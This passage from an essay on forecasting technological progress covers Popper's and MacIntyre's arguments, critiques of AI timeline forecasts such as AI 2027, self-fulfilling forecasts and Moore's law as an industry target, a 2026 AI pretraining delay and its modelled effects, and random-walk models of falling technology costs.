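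This argument is stronger than Popper's proof because it applies to outside observers too. But it covers only predictions that spell out a radically new concept, and people often know what an invention will do long before they know how it will work. According to Mises Wire, some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. A Stone Age forecaster could likewise have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads.

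Many discoveries are also not radical in MacIntyre's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts how the astronomers Adams and Leverrier independently noticed that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory required and calculated where an unknown planet must be to explain it. Galle then found Neptune there. Adams and Leverrier could predict what another scientist would discover because the theory they needed already existed.

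Nuclear fusion is a harder case for both sides. Physicists have understood the idea of a fusion power station for decades, so a forecaster can predict when the first commercial one will open without inventing anything, and MacIntyre's argument doesn't directly apply. But if engineers still need a material or method that nobody has thought of, the date depends on an idea the forecaster cannot describe.

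*Notes on After Virtue* (2025), a reader's summary of MacIntyre's book, lists three sources of unpredictability that he identified besides radical new concepts. People cannot predict actions of their own that they have not yet decided on. Social life is like several games played at once, and the players may learn only afterwards which game they were in. Small accidents can also have enormous effects, as in Pascal's remark that the face of the earth would have changed if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter.

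MacIntyre also identified four sources of predictability in human affairs. People coordinate their lives by schedules. Statistical regularities hold even where nobody can explain them, such as those Quetelet found in crime. Nature is regular, and so are some causal relations in social life, such as the effect of social position on a person's opportunities. MacIntyre thought people need some predictability to carry out long projects, and some unpredictability to avoid becoming mere objects in other people's projects.

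Technical progress depends partly on new concepts, which on this view are unpredictable, and partly on things that follow a schedule, such as research budgets, the training of engineers and the planning of new factories. A forecaster who expects steady progress is in effect assuming that the scheduled part matters more.

### Prediction and prophecy

Popper distinguished conditional scientific predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Scientists mostly make conditional predictions. They can prophesy an eclipse only because they combine conditional laws with the knowledge that the required conditions hold. In Popper's view, historicists take the astronomer's success as typical of science and expect to foretell revolutions in the same way.

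The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, draws the line between prediction and prophecy differently. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he uses "prediction" for a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, and "prophecy" for any claim to know what nobody can yet know. A forecast that depends on future discoveries is therefore prophecy, even if it looks scientific. *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) had already argued that even the distant future of the Sun depends on what intelligent beings learn to do to stars and whether they choose to do it.

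That example also shows a problem with the distinction. Few people would call an astronomer a prophet for calculating how long the Sun's fuel will last. The calculation is useful because it shows what will happen unless someone intervenes, and because intervention seems remote. A forecaster of battery prices can make the same defence by saying what will happen unless some discovery changes the trend. Deutsch would want to know what explanation supports the battery forecast. This is a fair demand for better reasons, and some trend forecasts might meet it.

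### Do climate forecasts and AI forecasts differ in kind?

Popper's second criticism was that historicists mistake trends for laws, although trends last only as long as the conditions behind them. He agreed that observing trends can be useful, but thought each one needs an explanation. In his view, historicists go wrong because they think their favourite trend depends on no conditions at all. The historicist, he wrote, "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change". The population equation of 1960 fits this criticism well, since it failed when extra output no longer led to extra people.

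Masrani made the same criticism of longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future should be a leading moral priority. Many longtermists worry about AI escaping human control, but Masrani argued that Popper had already shown such long-range forecasts of human history to be impossible. Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute replied on an online forum, and their exchange is one of the clearest recent tests of Popper's distinction.

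Daniel mainly argued that forecasts of climate and of AI differ in degree, not in kind. He said Popper's argument would also apply to climate policy, because how much the world warms by 2100 and how much harm this does depend on future batteries, solar cells, carbon capture and ways of adapting, which all depend on future knowledge. Yet few people conclude that planning for climate change is pointless. Climate forecasters extend current trends and work out what follows, and AI forecasters can do the same. For example, they can work out when a computer as powerful as a brain would become affordable if Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued.

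Masrani replied that the two cases differ in kind, because climate forecasts rest on laws and AI forecasts only on trends. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat wherever it is. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation, a nineteenth-century principle of thermodynamics, implies that warmer air can hold more water vapour, which adds to the warming. No such law guarantees that transistor counts will keep doubling. Masrani compared extending such trends to a headline announcing that all Americans will be obese by 2048, an example of what the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg calls false linearity.

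Each of them is right about part of a climate forecast. Physics can estimate how much the planet will warm if the air contains a given amount of greenhouse gas. It does not predict that amount, which depends on people and their inventions, so climate scientists publish separate projections for different levels of emissions. In a 2019 study, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections, from models dating back to 1970, against the warming that followed. Ten closely matched the observations. The number rose to 14 when the team corrected for the difference between the greenhouse gases and other influences the modellers had assumed and those that actually occurred. The physics therefore did better than the guesses about human activity, as Popper would have expected, but even the uncorrected forecasts were often good.

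Masrani's own account of climate science supports a narrower contrast with AI forecasting than the one he draws. In an appendix that relies on the forecaster Nate Silver, he treats only modest claims as secure, chiefly that the greenhouse effect exists and that more greenhouse gas will bring more warming. He regards many detailed forecasts for 80 or 100 years ahead as close to meaningless, so on his view a detailed climate forecast for 2100 has some of the same faults as a forecast of AI.

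AI forecasters do have some conditional relations, such as the "scaling laws" that link the computing power used to train a model to the size of its errors. Despite their name, these are curves fitted to experimental results, and there is no accepted theory of how far they extend. Masrani's question about which laws govern AI forecasts therefore still applies. AI has improved a great deal since he asked it, but that improvement does not show that the trend is a law.

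The two also drew different lessons from past failures. Daniel cited Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which forecast mass famine in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) as warnings against planning only for what looks well defined. Masrani used the same books as examples of people treating trends as laws. Ehrlich's book supports Masrani's point, since its forecast assumed that population would keep growing exponentially and that no technical or social progress would help to feed it. *The Limits to Growth* is a weaker example. It projected that sudden decline would come by 2072, still decades away, if growth trends did not change, and it said that people could change them.

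Towards the end, Masrani narrows the gap further by conceding that he objects only to extending a trend arbitrarily far. Somebody then has to decide how far is too far for a given trend, and the answer will be a matter of degree. It might be three years for one technology and thirty for another.

The philosopher Richard Hudelson, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argued in 1980 that Popper had failed to show that laws of social development cannot exist, and that Marx had not confused laws with trends as Popper claimed. *Historical Laws*, a critical review from 1959, criticized Popper for defining historicism in a selective way that tied it to totalitarianism. However, neither criticism provides a working law of history, and neither do the curves fitted to population and output.

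### Odds on ideas that nobody has had

Many forecasters accept that they cannot describe future discoveries and offer probabilities instead. One of Masrani's critics illustrated this with a coin toss. Before the toss, a person can say there is a 50% chance that a minute later they will know the coin landed heads, which seems to be a sound prediction about future knowledge. Masrani answered that it predicts only that someone will *have* knowledge, not what the knowledge will be. The critics replied that anyone would expect to know the result whatever the odds, so "50%" is a claim about which result to expect.

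The critics seem to have the stronger argument in this exchange, but a coin is an easy case because everyone knows its two sides. Nobody can list all the scientific ideas that people might have in the next fifty years, so nobody can divide the probability among them. Deutsch observes that people in 1900 had no conception of nuclear power or the internet, so they did not consider them unlikely.

Forecasters can avoid part of this difficulty by asking whether a discovery will be made by a given date instead of what it will be. Nobody can list every possible answer to "Which theory will unite gravity with quantum mechanics?", but "Will physicists agree on such a theory by 2050?" can only be answered yes or no, so a forecaster can give odds without knowing anything about the theory. The odds might be based on how long similar problems have taken to solve. To be useful, they must also be calibrated,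 meaning that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Logic cannot establish this, so a Popperian can fairly ask to see how accurate past forecasts have been.

The method still requires someone to think of the question. Nobody in 1900 was estimating the odds of an atomic bomb, but the idea came soon after physicists learned how much energy radioactive atoms contain. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, 31 years before anyone used one. The most important discoveries may be ones nobody thinks to ask about, and accurate forecasts on the questions people do ask do little to prepare anyone for them.

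### The argument against AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI systems that automate AI research might soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Brett Hall, a podcaster who explains Deutsch's philosophy, made a long series of videos against it, and others have since made the same argument. They say that future knowledge depends on creative guesses that nobody has made yet, so a forecast of AI research is prophecy however much mathematics supports it. In their view, the forecasters don't answer this objection by admitting that their dates may be wrong, because they would still be assuming that the outcome is coming and only the timing is in doubt.

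The complaint about timing is a good objection to treating superintelligence as certain, since a forecaster who is unsure when it will arrive should usually leave some probability that it never will. The complaint is weaker against a scenario presented as one possible course of events.

*AI 2027* also avoids MacIntyre's paradox better than its critics allow. The breakthroughs in AI research that it describes use ideas that researchers had already published, such as letting a model reason in its own internal numbers instead of in words, so predicting them did not require inventing a new concept. The forecast did require guessing that known ideas would work at a larger scale and that whatever else was necessary would be discovered in time. Popper's argument applies to the second guess, because it concerns ideas whose content nobody knew.

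The argument also limits what sceptics can claim. Some who use it also say that today's kind of AI will never lead to a mind that creates knowledge, and that building one will take a breakthrough in philosophy. These are claims about what future research will find, and if nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge, nobody can be sure that the breakthrough is far away or that AI needs it. Popper himself was not always careful about this. In *The Open Universe*, he wrote that the origins of life and consciousness are "at present, and perhaps for ever, beyond our scientific understanding". Maynard Smith found this defeatist and hoped to live to see the origin of life explained.

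### Planning without prophecy

Daniel's most practical complaint was that Popper's argument would rule out ordinary planning. Governments and companies have to prepare for economic, social and technical development, even though it depends on new knowledge.

Popper proposed what he called piecemeal social engineering, in which planners pursue one specific goal at a time so that they can see whether a measure has harmful side effects and correct it. A city that wants cleaner air can restrict the dirtiest engines, measure the result for two years and then adjust the rule, without forecasting transport in 2080. Popper saw this as the political counterpart of testing a scientific theory. Its main advantage is that it works even when the planners' expectations turn out to be wrong.

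This approach works best when mistakes show up quickly and people can undo them. But a government designing a dam to last a century has to assume something about future demand for water and power. If it leaves new technology out of the calculation, it is implicitly forecasting that no important technology will appear, which is the assumption that misled Ehrlich.

Planners can allow for discoveries they cannot predict by paying to keep their options open. French law requires the country's planned underground store for nuclear waste to remain reversible for at least a hundred years, so that later generations can retrieve the waste if they find something better to do with it. This requirement depends on a judgement that a useful discovery within the century is likely enough to justify the extra cost, but not on knowing what the discovery might be.

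## The view that choices and reactions to forecasts shape the outcome

The French lawmakers who required a reversible waste store assumed that people would still be making decisions about it a century later. Historians and sociologists of technology complain that forecasters often forget such decisions. A curve of rising speeds or falling costs leaves out the budgets, laws, rivalries and beliefs behind it, so readers easily mistake the trend for a property of the technology. Critics call this mistake technological determinism, the belief that technology develops according to its own logic and that society can only adapt.

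### Does technology have momentum of its own?

Kevin Kelly, a former executive editor of *Wired*, defends something close to determinism. On his website, The Technium, he describes a curve of rising speeds that pointed to satellites and an early Moon landing, when even the most hopeful enthusiasts expected no landing before about 2000. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, when the curve had predicted, and American astronauts reached the Moon 12 years later. The curve did not factor in the secret Soviet programme, and Kelly asks whether it was a self-fulfilling prophecy or revealed a deep-rooted trend.

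The later history of speed supports the critics, because the curve held only while two governments were paying for it. The crew of Apollo 10 set a human speed record in May 1969 that stood for more than half a century. Uncrewed probes went on to fly much faster, so physics was not the obstacle. NASA's share of US federal spending peaked at over 4% in 1966, during the race with the Soviet Union, and fell to about 1% by the mid-1970s.

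The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), accepts that technologies often improve along persistent paths, but considers it misleading to call these paths natural. A path can seem natural simply because everyone takes it for granted. One of his cases is the laser gyroscope, which senses an aircraft's rotation with beams of light instead of a spinning wheel. According to a review in *Books & Culture*, he shows that it came to dominate aircraft navigation largely through a self-fulfilling prophecy. If manufacturers expect lasers to win, they move research money from spinning wheels to lasers. Lasers then improve faster, which makes the prediction seem to have been right from the start.

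MacKenzie also discusses the historian David Noble's study of automated machine tools in the United States. Engineers could have built machines that recorded and played back a skilled machinist's movements, or machines that followed coded instructions. Industry chose the second approach, known as numerical control. An engineer who had worked on both explained that playback left the machinist in charge of speed and output, while numerical control gave that power to management. Nobody could calculate the future costs reliably, so managers and engineers relied on their existing preference for methods that weakened manual workers' position.

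MacKenzie doesn't think such preferences can override everything else. Noble concluded that capitalists ultimately pursue domination more than profit. MacKenzie replies that a company that put control ahead of profit would shrink or fail unless something protected it, and that American toolmakers later lost out to Japanese rivals who cared less about controlling their workers. People can choose between technical paths, but a company may lose out to competitors because of its choice.

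MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* argues that the danger of determinism is political. People who should help decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use a technology may not take part if they think its course is already settled, which makes the predicted course more likely.

### What people disagree about when they disagree about AI

Fisher and Severini extend this criticism to AI. They divide writers on its future into "transformationalists", who expect AI to match human intelligence and remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They think the two camps disagree more about history than about technology. Each camp has to take a position on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how much of the past is a guide to the future, and whether innovations will multiply faster than the bottlenecks that hold up further progress. Progress accelerates if innovations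 multiply faster and stagnates if bottlenecks do.

The disagreement between Kurzweil and Modis is good evidence for this claim. Modis's research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, yet Kurzweil saw continuing exponential growth where Modis saw the middle of an S-curve. Surveys of experts may have the same problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's style of argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and relied on surveys of AI researchers instead. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of those invited had replied, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people conducting the survey. Many respondents may already have shared the view of history that Bostrom was trying to avoid.

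But Fisher and Severini underestimate what evidence can settle. In January 2025, they reported the economist Daron Acemoglu's worry that AI trained on human behaviour would reproduce it but never do better. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, observes in a November 2026 essay (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) that AI has since overtaken people in one domain after another. Researchers can also measure bottlenecks. Fisher and Severini themselves cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. A person's view of history may determine how far they extend that trend, but the trend itself is a matter of fact.

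Their argument is stronger for social effects. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that powerful technologies spread slowly because using them well requires deep social and economic changes, and people fight over which changes to make and who should benefit. He cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who note that air traffic control still uses some mid-twentieth-century technology. A forecast of AI's capabilities is therefore a poor guide to when organisations will use them.

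Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in inevitability reinforces itself. A government or company that thinks someone will inevitably build human-level AI has a strong reason to build it first. They write that if such AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

### Moore's law as a shared target

In the chip industry, companies turned a forecast into a plan. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. According to the historian Cyrus Mody in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the industry came to need that prediction because making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different companies supply the machines and materials for each. A chemical company gains little from a coating that can hold finer patterns if nobody has built a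 machine to print them. Each company has to start work years ahead, without fully knowing the others' plans.

Moore's law gave chipmakers and their suppliers a common date to aim for. From the 1990s, industry roadmaps used it to set benchmarks for almost every part of the manufacturing process, so that a company, government agency or university could work on one part and expect the rest to be ready. Such a schedule can also hold progress back, since a supplier that finishes two years early may have no buyers.

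Mody describes a disagreement about how much freedom this left. Kelly thinks the pace is inherent in the materials, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress that the leading institutions in effect passed because it helped them coordinate. Mody adds that even chief executives feel bound by the law, because each believes collaborators and competitors are bound by it. He borrows MacKenzie's remark that economics is "an engine, not a camera", meaning that economists help make the markets they describe.

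People also had to solve problems that don't appear on the curve. According to Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022), designing chips with ever more transistors would have required an exponentially growing number of engineers if software hadn't automated much of the work in the 1980s. Without that software, the doubling would have ended early in the decade, at about 150,000 transistors per chip. Transistors would still have shrunk, because manufacturers had separate economic reasons to make them smaller.

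The last edition of the international roadmap, published in 2016, forecast that a key dimension of transistors would stop shrinking in about 2021. A broader roadmap for computing succeeded it. Transistor counts kept rising. Nvidia's leading data-centre processor had 15.3 billion transistors in 2016, and its 2024 successor had 208 billion, a doubling every 2.1 years. But the newer processor joins two pieces of silicon, and the count per piece doubled only about every 2.9 years.

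The trend continued without its official target, though more slowly by some measures. This doesn't show that the target was unimportant. By 2016 only a handful of companies still made the most advanced chips, compared with about twenty in the early 2000s, and so few companies can coordinate with suppliers directly. Further shrinking had also become harder and more expensive before the roadmap ended, which could explain both the slowdown and the decision to end it.

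### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Reflexivity* is the effect a forecast has on what it predicts when people hear the forecast and react. The sociologist Robert Merton made the idea famous in 1948 with the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. The bank then fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may take another route and leave it clear.

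In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) traces the difference to two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, as when drivers avoid a road they expect others to take. Chip companies behaved like trackers when they followed the roadmap. Von Foerster hoped for the reverse effect when he used his forecast of a population doomsday to argue for birth control.

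Reflexivity makes a forecaster's record harder to interpret. A false theory's predictions can come true because people believed them, and people who act on a sound theory's warning can prevent the outcome it predicted. King and Mertens, who study the ethics of prediction, point out that a self-fulfilling prophecy produces no error signal. A forecaster who checks only for accuracy will find nothing to correct and may never learn that the forecast helped cause the outcome.

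People also react to progress itself. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Anton Leicht argues that very fast AI progress would provoke resistance that slows it. The computing power available in a given year depends mostly on decisions made years earlier, so if AI suddenly becomes very useful, running it for customers leaves less computing power for research. Companies that grow quickly may lose the culture that made them inventive, and sudden job losses would win votes for politicians who promise restrictions. Leicht compares the violent uprisings that followed the rapid automation of weaving with the milder reaction to the slower automation of farming. He doesn't estimate how large the effect would be, and he accepts that AI might speed up research enough to overcome it. But a curve fitted to years when few people had noticed AI would not include this resistance.

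### Scriven's contrary agent

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) imagined an extreme case of self-defeating prediction, in which a person cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option to choose. He called such a person "contrapredictive". Suppose someone values tea at 10 and coffee at 7, and gains a further 5 from doing something the predictor didn't expect. They will choose coffee (12) over tea (10) if the predictor expects tea, and tea (15) over coffee (7) if the predictor expects coffee. The person is contrapredictive because the 5 gained from surprise is greater than the difference of 3 between the options.

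Scriven then supposed that this person has all the predictor's information and can work out what follows from it before choosing. If the information implies that the person will order tea, the person can see this and will order coffee, and vice versa. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the person can work it out without hearing it.

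A third person who watches both might still foresee the choice, but only if the chooser doesn't know what the third person knows or doesn't care about proving that person wrong. A chooser with ten options can defeat up to nine predictors at once by picking an option that none of them predicted. Predictions of percentages can fail too, since a contrary person who is told that they will pick tea 70% of the time can pick it 30% of the time. Scriven thought that other people could explain such choices afterwards, even though nobody could have inferred them beforehand, and he did not conclude that they have no causes.

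The philosophers David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both parties could finish their calculations. Each would have to work out what the other was calculating, and there may be no amount of time that is enough for both.

Even if the proof is sound, few of the people who drive technical progress resemble Scriven's agent. An engineer rarely wants to disprove a forecast of battery prices just to prove it wrong. But people who hear a forecast of harm often have good reason to make it false, and sometimes have the power to do so.

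### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

A forecaster who knows how people will react can include the reaction in the forecast. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this for market prices in 1954, and Herbert Simon showed it for election polls in the same year. Suppose that announcing that a share p of households will adopt a new heating system leads a share

0.3 + 0.4p

to adopt it. Announcing 0.3 is wrong, because it produces 0.42. Announcing 0.42 produces 0.468, which is closer. The forecast that comes true is the one that equals its own result:

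p = 0.3 + 0.4p, so 0.6p = 0.3 and p = 0.5.

Mathematicians call this value a fixed point. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that one exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, and stays within fixed bounds. For example, if the forecast is a single share between 0 and 1, the result must also lie in that range. The result is therefore at or above the forecast when the forecast is 0, and at or below it when the forecast is 1. Because the result changes without jumps, the two must be equal at some value from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to many quantities at once.

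If people act against any forecast, there may be no number that comes true once announced. Suppose that a forecast below 0.5 leads 80% of households to adopt the system and a forecast of 0.5 or more leads 20% to adopt it. Every forecast is then wrong, because adoption jumps from 80% to 20% without ever matching the number announced. Contrariness alone does not rule out a correct forecast. If adoption always came to 1 − p, where p is the announced forecast, a forecast of 0.5 would come true. Scriven's agent escapes prediction by switching completely from one option to another, but a large crowd of mildly contrary people may change its behaviour smoothly.

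The assumption that people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast can be challenged, because people come in whole numbers. If a committee of five always reverses the forecast, predicting two votes in favour produces three and predicting three produces two, so no forecast is right. Among millions of households, the rounding hardly matters. But only observation, not mathematics, can show that a real population reacts without jumps. Published election forecasts that came true are simpler evidence that public predictions can be correct.

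The forecaster also has to know how people will react, including how far they believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera notes that this is demanding. If households in the example responded only half as strongly, adoption would be 0.3 + 0.2p. Announcing 0.5 would then produce 0.4, and the correct announcement would be 0.375. In Palacio-Vera's model, people learn from their errors, and a correct public forecast can be possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. This only works if a correct private forecast is possible and a substantial number of people are hermits, whose contrary behaviour steadies the outcome.

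When nearly everyone acts in line with a forecast, more than one forecast may be able to come true. If depositors trust the forecaster, an announcement that a bank is safe keeps their money in place, while an announcement that it is failing prompts withdrawals that bring it down. Either forecast would be accurate, but the forecaster would be choosing the outcome as much as predicting it. Forecasts that one technology will defeat its rivals can work the same way.

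Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. One difficulty is that a public forecast can reveal the information behind it, so traders react to that information as well as to the forecast.

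The fixed-point result therefore shows that public forecasts of human behaviour need not fail, but it is of little help to technology forecasters, who seldom have the measurements of people's reactions that the equation requires. The chip roadmaps had an unusual advantage because experts from the companies that would react to the targets helped to write them.

### A six-week delay in 2026

Amodei's essay says that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The company wanted time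 to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if needed.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research would continue, so pausing one activity for 42 days would slow overall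 progress only slightly.

A determinist can take this as support, because the head of a leading company made a deliberate and costly choice and the projected date hardly moved. Competition also limits such choices, much as it limited those of the chip makers. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

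Critics of determinism can answer that the effect is small because of what Anthropic chose to leave running. Amodei also announced an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from Lifland's group and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. They consider this too little, because researchers would keep using the previous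 model, which is only slightly worse.

All these figures are projections from a model of AI progress, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay. But they suggest that the effect of a choice depends heavily on which activity it restricts and how many companies it applies to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If that is right, a slowdown across the American industry would slow its Chinese rivals too, and change the trend far more than one company's delay.

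## The view that trends can be extrapolated with a known margin of error

Forecasters who extrapolate trends accept that trends can change. If the whole American AI industry slowed down, for example, any forecast that assumed its earlier rate of progress would be wrong. These forecasters claim only that they can measure how far past extrapolations missed and attach that margin of error to the next forecast. Astronomers do much the same when they give a standard error for the path of an eclipse in the year 3000, which is uncertain because the Earth rotates unevenly.

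*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) makes the most thorough case for this view. Nobody can know that a historical trend will continue, but hindcasts can show how accurate past forecasts would have been if they had assumed it would. Across thousands of such trials on dozens of technologies, the errors may follow a pattern even if the inventions don't. A forecaster who knows the pattern can give odds without believing in a law of progress. The forecaster still has to assume that future errors will resemble past ones, which is a weaker assumption but can also fail.

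### Two rules for falling costs

Researchers now apply "Moore's law" not only to chips but to any technology whose cost, after inflation, falls by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p₀e^(μt).

Here p₀ is the starting cost and μ is the yearly change in the cost's natural logarithm. For small values, μ is close to the yearly percentage change, so a μ of −0.10 means the cost falls by a little under 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond estimate μ at −0.02 for American milk and −0.50 for transistors, whose cost fell by about 39% a year.

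Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, related cost to experience instead of time. In 1936 he reported that aircraft became cheaper by a roughly fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law is

p = Bx^(−w),

where x is cumulative production and B and w are constants. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate w at 0.38 for solar modules, the panels without their mountings and wiring. Each doubling of production therefore multiplies the price by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77. The usual explanation is that companies learn by doing, though larger factories and research spending probably contribute.

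Moore's law and Wright's law are trends rather than laws, since neither includes the conditions under which it must hold. They seem to express opposite views of progress. Taken literally, Moore's law implies that costs fall over time whatever anyone does, while Wright's law implies that they depend on how much people build.

Wright's law and Moore's law are very hard to tell apart in practice because, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, they are equivalent when cumulative production grows exponentially. If cumulative production is x = Ae^(gt), it doubles at equal intervals, so a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. Substituting x into Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with μ = −wg. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues measure g as 0.318 and w as 0.380, which imply a μ of −0.121, the same figure they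 get from prices alone. Cumulative production often looks exponential even when yearly production is erratic, because a running total smooths out yearly variation.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six rules of this kind by testing how well each would have predicted the costs of 62 technologies from earlier data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors on new data, which suggests that its extra parameter was fitting noise. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

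When Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, Wright's law did only slightly better, even though its forecasts used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

The choice matters more to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology. Under Wright's law, a subsidy that speeds up production makes costs fall faster, while under Moore's law it has no effect on them. Lafond and colleagues consider the correlation between cost and cumulative production well established, but not the causal link, because lower prices also increase sales. Military orders in the Second World War offer a partial test, because governments increased production for reasons other than price. A later study of that period found signs that demand pushed costs down, but also that a simple time trend predicted costs about as well.

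### The random walk behind the forecast

The simplest way to apply Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs, which treats every departure from the line as temporary. Nagy and colleagues used this method. By 2009 the cost of solar power had risen above its long-term line, so their forecast for it begins with a sudden drop back to the line, which looks odd.

Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost instead. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

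y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K. This is a random walk with drift, and in it the shocks accumulate. If a shortage makes a product 10% dearer this year, its cost in every later year is also 10% higher than it would have been. On average this version forecast more accurately than the straight line, especially over short horizons.

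Adding up the changes over the next τ years gives

y(t+τ) = y(t) + μτ + the sum of τ future shocks.

The forecaster does not know the true drift and has to estimate it as the average of the last m yearly changes. Because the changes add up, this average is just the total change over the m years divided by m, so only the first and last costs affect it. Call the estimate μ̂. Future shocks average zero, so the point forecast is

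ŷ(t+τ) = y(t) + μ̂τ.

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves the error:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of τ future shocks.

One part of the error comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m independent changes, each with variance K², has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so this part contributes K²τ²/m. The accumulated shocks contribute K² for each future year, or K²τ in all. The past shocks that distort the estimate are independent of the future ones, so the two variances add:

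error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

Good and bad years partly cancel, so the typical error from shocks grows with the square root of the forecast horizon. An error in the estimated trend repeats every year, so its effect grows in direct proportion to the horizon. The two errors are equal when the horizon, τ, equals the number of years of data, m. With 20 years of data, a forecast more than 20 years ahead is therefore typically affected more by error in the estimated trend than by shocks.

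Suppose the logarithm of a technology's cost has drifted by −0.10 a year over the last 20 years, with K = 0.15, and a company wants to forecast the cost in ten years. The expected change in the logarithm is −1, so the median forecast is e^(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The error variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20), or 0.34, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58. Two-thirds of the variance comes from accumulated shocks and one-third from uncertainty about the drift.

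The company also had to estimate K from limited data. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond use Student's t distribution, which gives more weight to extreme outcomes than the bell curve does. With 20 observations, a 95% range extends 2.09 standard deviations either side of the median. The range for the change in the logarithm is therefore −2.22 to +0.22, which puts the cost between 11% and 124% of today's. There is a 5% chance that the cost won't fall at all, even after two decades of falling by almost 10% a year.

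### Six thousand forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, including industrial chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources, household appliances, foods and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant fall. For each technology and possible starting year, they estimated the drift and K from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast the cost in every later year on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 made for no more than 20 years ahead. Five changes are very few for estimating a trend, but the short window let them test many more forecasts.

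Transistor prices are far more volatile than milk prices, so the raw errors are not comparable. The researchers divided each error by the technology's own K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. If the theory is right, the rescaled errors for every technology and horizon should follow a single distribution.

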